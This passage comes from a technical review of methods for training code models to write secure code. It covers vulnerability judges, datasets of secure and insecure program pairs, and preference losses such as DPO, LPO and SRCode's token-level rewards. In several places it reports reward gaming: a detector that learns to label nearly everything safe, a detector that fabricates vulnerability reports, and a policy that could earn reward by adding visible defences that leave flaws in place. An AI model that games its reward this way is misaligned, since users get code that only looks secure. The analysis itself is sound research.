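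Li and colleagues trace R2Vul's poor result to explanations written by a model that had been given the answer. A detector trained on these explanations learns facts that were never in the code, and later fabricates vulnerability reports to match. They instead have the teacher model analyse each function eight times without the answer, and keep only the analyses that are correct. Training the detector to imitate these gave about three times as many correct pairs as training it to imitate explanations written with access to the answer.

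GPT-4.1 was also given the labels when it wrote the reasoning for SecCoderX's judge, so that judge may have the same problem. But the reasoning improved the judge's results, perhaps because the judge is given the CWE's name both in training and in use and so has less to invent.

The reward mattered as much as the method. When Li and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct labels, the detector ended up worse than after imitation alone, because it was often rewarded for lucky guesses. When they rewarded naming the right type of weakness, it learned to call nearly everything safe, because that was easier than identifying the type. The best version used a second language model to score each analysis on the type of weakness, its location and the explanation of its cause. SecCoderX's judge was trained on labels, which fits the earlier estimate that GRPO changed how often the judge flagged code but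 not how well it distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

Lucky guesses are common. Among 400 answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B, 138 correctly said that a function was vulnerable, but only about 15 of those identified the real cause. The judge's reasoning matters even though the code policy never sees it, because a verdict that doesn't depend on the real fault won't change when the policy fixes that fault. If a judge fails the pasted product search because the function doesn't limit the length of `term`, it will fail the parameterised version too.

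Li and colleagues found that five rounds of imitation before GRPO produced a worse final detector than three, because the model's answers became too uniform for it to explore alternatives. Preference training, however, kept benefiting from more imitation. They also tried removing the functions that the starting model always or never got right, which should have avoided groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. This lowered the share of correct pairs by about 15 percent in relative terms, probably because a function the detector never gets right at the start can become useful for training once the detector improves.

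In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B scored the explanations and made one mistake in 400 cases that the researchers checked by hand, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59. Both judges had a description of the vulnerability and the code that fixed it. A judge scoring a new program from a code policy has neither and must find the fault itself, so these results don't show how accurate it would be.

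### Comparing two programs

A judge can also compare two programs and choose the safer one. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, trained models called CodeFavor to do this. A CodeFavor model receives a task, two programs and a criterion such as security, and picks the program that better meets the criterion. About a third of the roughly 62,000 training pairs were based on real changes to Python projects, with the later version counted as better. For the rest, Llama-3-8B wrote a program and the larger Llama-3-70B improved it. The team showed the model each pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favour the first position.

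The security test used 207 pairs of programs. Each pair consisted of a program that a static analyser had flagged and a version that GPT-4o had repaired until the analyser found nothing. A model got half a point for each pair it called a tie.

| Judge | Score on the security pairs |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1% |
| CodeFavor models, 7 to 12 billion parameters | 90–99% |
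| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% |
| Three developers, by majority | 59.7% |

These scores are far higher than any in the SecCoderX comparison, but the task is much easier. The judge only has to pick which of two programs has a fault, and it can compare them to see what differs. The faults are also ones that an analyser's patterns can find, such as a call to a known dangerous function. A score of 98 percent here doesn't mean that a model could determine whether a single program is secure.

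The developers' low score comes mostly from ties. They rated 74 percent of the pairs as equally secure, and when they chose one program, they were right about 87 percent of the time. Most had programmed for at least two years, but they were generalists, and Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may need specialist knowledge. In one pair, both programs look up a running process by its ID. One uses `os.popen`, which is open to command injection through the ID, and the other uses `subprocess.run`, which isn't. All three developers chose the `os.popen` version as more secure. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the pair a tie because it wrongly classed both programs as vulnerable.

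Strong models also made mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once preferred a program that used `exec`, a Python function that runs any text as code, because it misread the other program as using `exec` too. CodeFavor's own model made the same choice. In another case, the benchmark's original instruction asked for a SHA-1 hash, an outdated way of computing a fingerprint of data. DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the program that used SHA-1 to one that used the safer SHA-256, because the SHA-1 program followed the instruction. The team rewrote the instructions to avoid favouring either program. During training, a prompt that asks for something unsafe could sway a judge in the same way if the judge sees the task.

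CodeFavor models also scored lower on security when the criterion was left blank, with one falling from 95 to 83 percent and another from 92 to 74. A general request for good code lowered scores by at most three points, so the models didn't need a detailed description of the fault. Leaving comments in the code for both training and testing also reduced the second model's score, to 79 percent. The researchers suspect that reassuring comments make faulty code look better. Removing comments before the judge reads a program is an easy precaution.

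Pairwise judging is awkward in an online loop. Comparing every pair in a group of ten rollouts takes 45 comparisons, while judging each rollout separately takes only ten judgments. A CodeFavor model can reduce the computation by answering with a single token, "A" or "B", but then it gives no reasons to check. It also picks a winner even when both programs are vulnerable, with no indication that both are unsafe.

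## Building pairs of secure and insecure programs

Offline training reuses the same pairs on every pass through the data, so the people who build the set have to find its faults before training begins.

### What a good pair needs

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) sets out requirements for the program pairs in SafeCoder's dataset. Both programs should answer the same request, do the same job, and be identical except in the parts that matter for security. The labels should also be correct. In one pair, both programs generate an RSA encryption key and differ only in its length, which is 1024 bits in the insecure program and 2048 bits in the secure one.

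The two product searches also differ in only one line. But suppose the secure half of that pair looked like this:

```python
def search(conn, term):
    """Return matching products."""
    try:
        cur = conn.cursor()
        cur.execute("SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?", (term,))
        return cur.fetchall()
    except Exception as e:
        print("Search failed:", e)
        return []
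```

Apart from indentation, the secure program has six lines that are missing from the insecure version, which pastes input into its query. Only one of the six prevents SQL injection, but training on the pair favours them all. The other five are likely to recur in other pairs. A pair about file paths has a different fix, but its secure program may well have the same `try` block if the same author wrote it. Over thousands of such pairs, the `try` block becomes the most consistent difference between secure and insecure programs, and the policy can learn to put one around a query that still has input pasted into it.

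The extra lines also change what the program does when the database is down. The original would have raised an error, but this version reports to the shop's visitors that no products match.

A pair is just as misleading if its secure program does less than the insecure one. If the secure program avoided the injection by ignoring `term` and returning a fixed list, the pair would teach the policy to drop features, a behavior that Dai and colleagues found in their re-tests. A wrong label does the most direct harm, because training then makes the policy more likely to write the vulnerable program.

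### Fixes from real projects

When a developer fixes a vulnerability, the project's history contains the program before and after the fix, which makes a natural pair of insecure and secure versions. But the same commit often changes unrelated code too, which is why datasets like DiverseVul and CrossVul have so many wrong labels.

He and colleagues therefore searched GitHub in two steps. They first looked for signs of a security fix, such as keywords, because this check is fast enough to run on a huge number of commits. They then ran CodeQL on the remaining candidates to verify that the change had removed a vulnerability. They gave GPT-4 both versions of the code and had it write a request that either version would answer. On average, the changed parts make up about 9 percent of a program's tokens.

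The search of 145 million commits yielded 465 pairs, or about one for every 312,000 commits. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search first produced 1,211 examples, and that He and colleagues then removed wrong ones by hand and reduced the number of examples of the most common weaknesses. The pairs cover 23 CWEs in six languages, but unevenly, with 71 examples of cross-site scripting and only one of CWE-732, which concerns files or other resources with overly generous permissions.

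To compensate, He and colleagues duplicated examples of each rare combination of weakness and language until there were 20 or 40. They report that this improved security and made training more stable. But 20 copies of one example contain only one way to make the mistake and one way to fix it. The set also contains only weaknesses that CodeQL can recognise.

In He and colleagues' own tests, mixing this small set with ordinary training data raised the share of secure programs from about 60 to about 90 percent across 60 test scenarios. The later re-tests, which also checked whether the programs worked, were much less favourable to SafeCoder.

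### Real vulnerabilities with model-written repairs

A language model can write the fix for a real vulnerability, so the pair doesn't depend on the developers' own changes. Vul2Safe, the data pipeline in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, does this for 3,289 C and C++ samples from PrimeVul, covering 14 CWEs.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, receives the vulnerable function along with its CWE, the project's commit message and a description of the vulnerability. It must rewrite the function with as few edits as possible, keeping the name, parameters and constants. These rules should make the two versions in each pair differ less than the code before and after many real fixes.

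A second prompt has the model check a repair, a step the paper calls self-reflection. The model reports whether the code is syntactically complete and whether it still contains the named weakness, and gives a reason if it does. Repair can take several rounds. The researchers also ran CodeQL on the repairs and audited a sample by hand, but the paper doesn't give the sample size or the number of errors they found.

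These checks can miss faulty repairs. A model that makes a mistake about a vulnerability when writing the repair may repeat it when checking the repair. The self-check also looks only for the named weakness, so a repair that introduces a different one can pass.

One of the paper's example tasks suggests that some wrong labels remained in the data. A PHP function that reads the status of an open network connection is labeled CWE-918, a weakness that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. But reading the status of an existing connection doesn't send a request. The task requires checks for null pointers, which prevent a crash and have nothing to do with CWE-918. Perhaps a security fix changed this function along with the faulty one. Self-reflection can't catch such an error, because a function that never had the weakness will pass a test for its absence.

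The researchers organised the data into 2,500 tasks, called PrimeVul+. In some tasks, the model decides whether code is vulnerable. In others, it repairs vulnerable code or writes a secure function from a description. The researchers used the detection and repair tasks for imitation training and the writing tasks for reinforcement learning, so they didn't use the pairs as preferences. The repair tasks use the pairs most directly, with the vulnerable function as the input and the repaired one as the answer.

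Results after imitation training but before reinforcement learning give some idea of the data's quality. The table shows the share of CWEval's C and C++ tasks for which each model wrote a working, secure program.

| Model | No security training | SafeCoder's training | PrimeVul+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9% | 19.2% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 13.5% | 8.4% | 26.9% |

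PrimeVul+ helped all three models, and SafeCoder's training helped none. However, nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that there were 52 tasks and that the gains from PrimeVul+ were about two, three and seven tasks. PrimeVul+ is also entirely C and C++, while SafeCoder's 465 pairs cover six languages. In a separate test on the fully trained Qwen model, leaving out the repair tasks lowered its security rate on CodeLMSec from 88.7 to 83.2 percent, so the repaired programs do seem to help.

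### Pairs written by a stronger model

If a model writes both programs in a pair, the supply of pairs no longer depends on which vulnerabilities developers have fixed. The main difficulty is confirming that each program is secure or insecure as intended.

For Secure-Instruct, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a CWE's description and an example from MITRE's website, and asked for deliberately vulnerable code. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 78 combinations of weakness and language, for a total of 1,560. The researchers then ran two analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, and kept only the 475 programs on which their results agreed.

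More than two thirds failed, perhaps because the models didn't write the requested weakness or because the analysers missed it, as CodeQL often did in Dai and colleagues' sample. Either way, the test favours weaknesses that both analysers recognise. The models then wrote five repairs for each confirmed program. After another check and the removal of overlaps with the test tasks, 856 pairs remained, covering 25 of the original 44 CWEs. These pairs come from at most 475 insecure programs, so many share the same insecure program.

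Li and colleagues also built a larger set of 15,600 programs by asking the models directly for secure code and keeping the programs that passed both analysers. It covers all 44 CWEs, partly because it's much easier to pass an analyser than to trigger one. But the programs have no insecure counterparts, so the set can only be used to train models by imitation.

DiSCo, the dataset from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, keeps nearly everything and tries to repair what is wrong instead of filtering it out. The researchers collected descriptions of 534 security issues from MITRE's website and the documentation for CodeQL and Bandit, along with 75 Python libraries prone to security problems. They sampled 10,000 prompts from combinations of the two so that GPT-4o wouldn't keep returning to the best-known weaknesses.

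Each prompt asked for a vulnerable program, a secure version "with minimal change", an explanation of each, and a one- or two-sentence task that either program could answer. The task could not mention the security issue. The programs could not contain comments, because GPT-4o could easily have revealed in them which program was secure. This produced 9,987 Python pairs covering 431 CWEs, about 23 per CWE on average. Generating and refining them cost about $100.

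The secure programs average 20.4 lines, compared with 17.8 for the insecure ones. Some of the extra length is unavoidable, since adding a missing check takes more code. But 26 percent of the tokens in the secure programs count as changed, compared with about 9 percent in SafeCoder's pairs, so GPT-4o's edits were fairly large for changes meant to be minimal.

In one example from the paper, the task is to fetch data from a web address with Python's `requests` library. The insecure program selects an outdated version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and turns off certificate checks. The secure program corrects both flaws but also makes extra changes, adding a ten-second timeout, a check for error responses and a `try` block that returns `None` if the request fails.

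The insecure program also crashes before it connects to anything, because it passes its TLS settings to `requests.get` through an argument called `context`, which that function doesn't accept. The policy is supposed to learn about encryption from this pair, but the programs also differ in whether they run. A static analyser wouldn't detect this problem, but running both programs on one ordinary input would reveal it.

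### How much refinement helps

CodeQL and Bandit flagged 37.4 percent of the GPT-4o programs that were meant to be secure, either because the original weakness remained or because the program had another one. One round of revision by GPT-4o lowered the share to 12.7 percent, and three rounds lowered it to 9.4 percent.

To find out how this affects training, they used LPO, their own preference method, to train StarCoder2-7B on different versions of the data. They tested security on SecurityEval and general ability on HumanEvalX, a set of short programming exercises with unit tests.

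| Version of the data | "Secure" programs flagged in the data | Insecure programs on SecurityEval | Exercises solved on HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

Before any training, the model wrote insecure programs 56.3 percent of the time and solved 33.2 percent of the exercises. The first round of refinement accounts for 19 points of the improvement in security, far more than any later change to the data. But CodeQL and Bandit also graded the SecurityEval results, so part of the gain may come from learning to write code that passes these two analysers. Some test tasks may also resemble the training pairs, because SecurityEval and DiSCo both draw on analyser documentation and public descriptions of weaknesses.

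Three rounds gave a slightly worse model than one on both measures. The gap in security is 0.8 points, or about five programs out of roughly 600, and the gap on HumanEvalX is about four exercises. Either could be due to chance, but the extra rounds didn't help, even though the data looked cleaner.

The researchers blame over-engineering, and their example supports them. A function was supposed to run the `file` command, which identifies a file's type. After one round, it still pasted the file name into a shell command, so a crafted name could run other commands. After three rounds, it looked like this:

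```python
safe_filename = shlex.quote(filename)
result = subprocess.run(['/usr/bin/file', safe_filename],
                        capture_output=True, text=True, check=True)
```

It also had two separate `except` clauses. In response to the analysers' feedback, GPT-4o had added two protections, passing the command as a list and quoting the file name with `shlex.quote`. The list alone prevents the injection, because no shell reads the command. `shlex.quote` adds quotation marks for a shell to remove, so without a shell they become part of the name. As a result, the program doesn't find files with a space in their names, such as `my notes.txt`, because it looks for a name that includes the quotation marks.

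Removing the pairs that were still flagged after one round made almost no difference to security, which casts some doubt on another of the researchers' explanations. Their trained model kept writing hard-coded passwords (CWE-259) and command injections, and they suspect that it learned these from the refined data, where GPT-4o often put a password directly into its login examples. This is plausible, because if both halves of a pair contain the same password, the comparison doesn't discourage it and imitating the secure half teaches it. But then removing the flagged pairs should have helped, and the overall rate of insecure programs didn't fall. These two weaknesses may have become less common, but the paper doesn't report their count for that version.

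### Pairs from the model being trained

ProSec takes both programs in each pair from the model that will be trained, so the insecure ones contain that model's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues build the pairs from tasks written to provoke a particular weakness.

1. The model writes several programs for a task.
2. A static analyser checks them. The programs it flags become the insecure halves.
3. The model receives a flagged program again, with the weakness named, and rewrites it.
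4. The analyser checks the new version. If it still finds a vulnerability, the repair can't serve as the secure half and is filtered out.

Each pair keeps the original task as its prompt, which doesn't mention security. Training on these pairs teaches the model to write secure code straight away that it could previously write only after someone had pointed out the fault.

One model writes both programs, the second as a revision of the first, so they should be similar in style. But the method can't teach a fix the model doesn't know, because a weakness the model never repairs yields no pairs. These weaknesses are probably the ones on which the model most needs help. The pairs are also suited to the model that wrote them, so a team that moves to a newer model has to sample and repair again to keep that advantage.

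The analyser doesn't check whether a repaired program still works, so these pairs can be flawed in the same way as DiSCo's over-engineered ones. Even good repairs could teach the policy to add protection everywhere, since the more protective program is preferred in every security pair. To prevent this, ProSec includes a second set of pairs, built from ordinary prompts, in which normal code is preferred to security-hardened code.

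Suppose the prompt is to filter a list of products by name, with no database involved. The normal program compares each name with the one requested. A hardened program might first reject any name that contains punctuation, to prevent SQL injection. It would then fail to find a "chef's knife", and the check would protect nothing because the program makes no SQL query. Training on a pair in which the normal program is preferred teaches the policy to leave out the check in this case.

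This only works if the normal program is safe. If it had a vulnerability that the hardened program prevented, the pair would teach the model to prefer the vulnerable program, which could undo some of the security training.

Ordinary prompts are plentiful, and most of them don't need a pair of this kind. Xu and colleagues choose among them using training dynamics, the changes in the model's probabilities for particular programs over the course of training. If training on the security pairs makes a good program less probable, a pair that favours that program can counteract the drop. A pair would add little if the program's probability hardly changes.

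ProSec's dataset is seven times as large as that of earlier work. Xu and colleagues report that models trained on it were 25.2 to 35.4 percent more secure than models trained with the earlier method, with no loss of general coding ability. However, they measured security and coding ability separately, so their results don't show whether the additional secure programs worked. ProSec lowered ESR when Wu and colleagues re-tested it, which suggests that some of those programs did not work.

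## Training on the pairs and directing the loss to the relevant code

Once a team has its pairs, it needs a loss that uses each preference to adjust the policy's probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) are widely used for this. Both score a program as a whole, even though its security may depend on a single line. Two newer methods, LPO and SRCode, are designed to focus training on that line.

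### Two losses that score whole programs

DPO starts with two copies of the model. The policy changes during training, and the reference stays frozen. For one pair, the loss given in *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding* (2025) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

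Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the secure program and y⁻ is the insecure one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, the product of its token probabilities, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in the policy's probabilities. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

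Each of the two terms inside the brackets acts as a reward for its program, so DPO needs no separate reward model. An update raises the probability of the secure program and lowers that of the insecure one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the size of this push depends on how wrongly the rewards rank the pair:

$$\text{push} = \beta\,\sigma\big(\text{reward}(y^-) - \text{reward}(y^+)\big)$$

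For our two product searches with β = 2, the push starts at 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the policy and the reference are identical and both rewards are 0. If, after some updates, the parameterised version is 1.5 times as probable as it was and the pasted version is half as probable, the rewards are 0.81 and −1.39, and the push is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the policy had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the push would be 1.8.

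The rewards measure how much the probability of each program has changed since training began, not how likely the policy is to write it. If the reference model wrote the pasted version ten times as often as the parameterised one, the policy would still write it more than three times as often when the push had fallen to 0.2. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO's ranking of two answers often doesn't match their actual probabilities.

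*SimPO* (2024) removes this mismatch by dropping the reference. Its loss, which *RainbowPO* (2024) sets out, compares the two programs by a(y), the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a(y^+) - a(y^-)\big] - \gamma\Big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

|y| is the number of tokens in y, so a program doesn't score worse merely for being longer. The margin γ is the lead that the secure program should have over the insecure one.

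### Six tokens out of two hundred

Suppose two 200-token programs differ in six tokens. Both losses add up the log-probabilities of all 200 tokens, so 97 percent of the terms come from shared code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* argues that this shared code obscures the training signal from the few tokens that matter.

Counting terms overstates the problem somewhat, because tokens before the first difference between the two programs have the same probabilities and cancel out in the subtraction. Shared tokens after that point don't cancel, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. For example, both product searches end with `return cur.fetchall()`, and DPO makes that line more probable after a parameterised query and less probable after a pasted one. The policy can therefore lower the loss by assigning less probability to the code that follows a pasted query, without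 becoming any less likely to write the query itself.

SimPO's averaging also makes the σ factor in the push respond weakly to changes in the six differing tokens. Suppose the policy gives each insecure token twice the probability of its secure counterpart and gives the shared tokens the same probability in both versions. The σ factor is then 0.63 with the settings in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, β = 2 and γ = 0.5. If training made each secure token twice as probable as its insecure counterpart instead, the factor would fall only to 0.61. To reach the margin through these tokens alone, each secure token would have to be about 4,000 times as probable as its counterpart.

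DPO adds the changes at the six token positions instead of averaging them, so it may stop too early. With β = 2, a 20 percent shift towards the secure token at each position cuts the gradient weight to a fifth of its starting value.

Six tokens in 200 is an extreme case. In DiSCo, 15.6 percent of the tokens in the average insecure program differ from the secure version, and the share is higher in the secure programs.

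### Localized Preference Optimization

Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), the method that *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduces, applies the preference loss only where the two programs differ.

1. Fine-tune the model by imitation to write a security note and then the secure program. The note names the CWE, describes the issue, and explains why one version is vulnerable and the other isn't.
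2. Compare the tokens of the two programs with `difflib`, a Python library that finds differences between sequences. Mark the tokens that appear only in the secure program with a 1 in a list called m⁺, and those that appear only in the insecure one with a 1 in m⁻. Everything else gets a 0, including the note, which is the same for both.
3. Train the model with the preference loss on the marked tokens and an imitation loss on the rest of the secure answer.

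With R standing for the note, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\Big[\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) + \alpha\, \overline{m}^+ \odot \log \pi_\theta(y^+, R|x)\Big]$$

$$\Delta = \beta\left(\frac{d^+}{|y^+|} - \frac{d^-}{|y^-|}\right)$$

$$d^+ = m^+ \odot \log \pi_\theta(y^+, R|x), \qquad d^- = m^- \odot \log \pi_\theta(y^-, R|x)$$

The symbol ⊙ keeps only the marked tokens and sums their log-probabilities, so d⁺ and d⁻ are the totals for the differing tokens in the secure and insecure programs. The bar over m⁺ swaps its ones and zeros, so the imitation term covers the note and the unmarked code. The coefficient α weights that term.

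In the product searches, the comparison would mark the `?` and the brackets around `term` in the secure version, and the plus signs and extra quotation marks in the vulnerable one. It would probably leave the word `term` unmarked because it appears in both versions.

LPO still divides by the length of the whole program, as SimPO does, so the mask removes the competing terms without pushing the six tokens any harder. LPO pushes them harder through its settings, β = 10 and γ = 5.4. In a 200-token program, these give each differing token a push of about 0.05, compared with about 0.006 under SimPO's settings. The imitation term, with α = 0.05, also gives each remaining token a push of 0.05.

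SafeCoder used a mask before LPO to restrict security training to the changed tokens, but it raises the probability of secure tokens and lowers that of insecure ones separately instead of comparing the two programs in one loss.

### LPO's results on four models

The researchers trained four models on DiSCo with each loss. The table shows the share of programs on SecurityEval in which CodeQL or Bandit found a fault, and the share of HumanEvalX exercises that the model solved on the first attempt.

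| Model | Insecure, untrained | Fine-tuned | DPO | SimPO | LPO | Exercises solved, fine-tuned | Exercises solved, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

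LPO had the lowest share of insecure programs in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security test. The exception was Phi-2 on the Python tasks from *Asleep at the Keyboard*, an early test of GitHub's Copilot, where 73.9 percent of programs were insecure after LPO, compared with 64.1 percent after DPO. That test has only 29 prompts, with five programs for each, so the gap is about 14 programs. The analysers also found more faults after LPO, 175 per hundred programs compared with 119 after DPO.

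Mistral lost eight points on HumanEvalX. On MBXP, a second set of exercises, LPO scored 0.3 to 3.5 points below fine-tuning for all four models. When the researchers read the faulty programs, they found extra `try` blocks and wrapper functions in place of simpler calls.

The ordinary exercises also use a different prompt from the security tests. The security prompt ends with a heading that calls for a security note before the code, whereas the exercise prompt leads straight into the code. The exercise scores therefore don't show how often the model's programs work when it writes a note first, as it did in the security tests.

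The trained StarCoder2 passed the analysers far more often than two much larger 2024 models instructed to keep security in mind. GPT-4o wrote insecure programs 53.2 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.6 percent. But the larger models solved about 90 percent of the HumanEvalX exercises, compared with 39 percent for StarCoder2, so the comparison doesn't show which model would write the most programs that are both secure and working.

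The analysers found 32 types of weakness in the original StarCoder2's programs. SafeCoder eliminated only one of these, SQL injection. LPO eliminated eight, but not SQL injection, which is the textbook case of a fault in a single line. The researchers suspect that DiSCo has too few consistent examples of it.

### Which part of LPO does the work

The researchers removed parts of LPO from StarCoder2's training one at a time.

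| Version | Insecure programs on SecurityEval | Exercises solved on HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the mask (SimPO) | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the imitation term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without the security note | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without prior fine-tuning | 12.1% | 35.5% |

The 20-point gain over SimPO may not be due to the mask alone, because the two runs also used different values of β and γ. The run without the imitation term gives a better test of the mask, because it used SimPO's values. There, adding the mask cut the share of insecure programs from 32.0 to 8.0 percent but lowered the score on the exercises by 11 points. Some of the programs counted as secure may be broken, since the researchers report that models trained without the imitation term write incoherent code that can pass the analysers.

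DPO and SimPO may also have been weak baselines. In all 16 combinations, their security scores stayed within four points of plain fine-tuning, and their exercise scores within one point. Losses aimed at the wrong tokens would probably still change something, so these runs may hardly have trained the models. The researchers chose learning rates (the size of each update) between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and found that LPO needed a higher one than the others. A high β could also have stopped DPO early, as in the six-token example. Running DPO with a range of settings would show how much of LPO's lead comes from localization.

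Removing the security note barely affected security, but it left the model solving far fewer exercises than it had before any training (33.2 percent). The researchers explain this by saying that the note keeps the model from over-optimising for security. The difference in prompts may also explain it. The exercises don't include the note, so preference training without it acts directly on the kind of answer they test, whereas training with it acts on code that follows a note. The note protects the exercise score only partially, because the score also fell when training included the note but not the imitation term.

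### DPO and BoNBoN on five models

Whole-program preference losses have had mixed results on code in general. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, compared DPO with BoNBoN on five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison also appeared in a software engineering conference paper, *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026).

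BoNBoN is meant to give a model the benefit of best-of-n sampling in a single attempt. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then learns to imitate the best one and to prefer it to the worst. In the York experiments, each model wrote its own answers, and each pair consisted of one that passed the tests and one that failed. Every model first learned to imitate the passing answers. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that the instruction-tuned versions solved on the first attempt.

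| Model | Start | After imitation | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

DPO did at least as well as BoNBoN on every instruction-tuned model but raised only one above its starting score, by about two problems out of 164. The models without instruction tuning had more room to improve. Llama-3 rose from 37.2 to 53.0 percent with DPO, which is still below the instruction-tuned version's starting score. BoNBoN did better than DPO on two of these five models and worse on three.

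The study mainly concludes that preference training improves qualities such as readability and style more reliably than correctness. A language-model judge rated those qualities out of ten. Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama-3's score rose from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO, but no other model gained more than 0.03. Some of the percentages quoted for models without instruction tuning are also calculated from very small numbers. CodeLlama's 75 percent improvement in quality is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84, and its 40 percent loss of correctness is a fall from about five solved problems to three.

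This comparison used no security benchmark, so it can't show whether either method would make code safer. For security, the thesis uses prompt rewriting instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The comparison does show that the same loss can help one model and harm another. Sivapiran found that a model that got worse during the imitation stage fully recovered only a quarter of the time. LPO also begins with imitation, so a team could test the model after that stage before continuing.

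### Token-level rewards in SRCode

Online training also has trouble targeting the relevant code, because a single reward for a whole rollout credits every token equally. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* addresses this with SRCode, which first trains the model by imitation on PrimeVul+'s detection and repair tasks. The model then writes its own programs for the remaining tasks, and PPO trains it on rewards for individual tokens.

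A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each rollout. It lists the tokens that make the code secure, such as a bounds check or a call to a safe function. It also decides whether the program has a vulnerability and sets a penalty according to severity. In a program of L tokens, the token t_j receives

$$r_j = r_{\text{orig}} + \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } t_j \text{ is on the teacher's list}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \; + \; \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}$$

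The first term comes from a separate reward model. The bonus α is 0.2, and the penalty r_global is 0 for a program without vulnerabilities.

The researchers also limit the penalty to 0.2. If that limit applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a vulnerable program of 200 tokens would lose at most 0.001 per token. If the teacher listed six of its tokens as secure, the program would gain 1.2 and lose at most 0.2. A secure program that needs no special safeguards would gain nothing from this part of the reward. The policy could therefore increase its reward by adding visible defences, whether or not they remove the vulnerability. The teacher also returns the text of the secure tokens but not their positions, so if it lists `size` because of a bounds check, every other `size` in the program may get the bonus too.

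The credit isn't limited to the listed tokens either, so the method is less local than its name suggests. PPO's critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and a token's advantage includes later rewards that exceed the estimate. A bonus for a bounds check can therefore also make the preceding code more probable, which is useful when an earlier line fetches the length that the check needs.

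The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with and without each component. The CWEval column gives the share of C and C++ tasks where the program was secure and worked. The other two columns give the share of programs or tasks that passed a security check.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Imitation | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Whole-program rewards | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
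| Imitation, then whole-program rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Token-level rewards | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Imitation, then token-level rewards (SRCode) | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Token-level rewards did better than whole-program rewards on all three tests, with or without imitation. On CWEval the difference after imitation was probably four tasks out of 52. SRCode didn't reduce scores on two sets of ordinary coding problems.

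The whole-program rewards made the imitation-trained model slightly worse on every test, so that reward probably had another flaw besides its coarseness. The two runs also seem to have had different judges, because removing the token-level bonus and penalty removes everything the teacher model contributed and leaves only the separate reward model. A fairer test would give the policy the teacher's verdict as one score for the whole program. Without that test, the gain could be due to either a better judge or finer rewards.

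One of the paper's examples has the same weakness. The task is to read an array index from text and return −1 if the index is invalid, without ending the program. After training with whole-program rewards, the model checks the index correctly but then calls `exit`. SRCode's version makes the same checks and returns −1. Both programs contain the bounds checks, which the teacher would list as secure, so the bonus for them doesn't explain the difference.

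### Faults that do not sit in a few tokens

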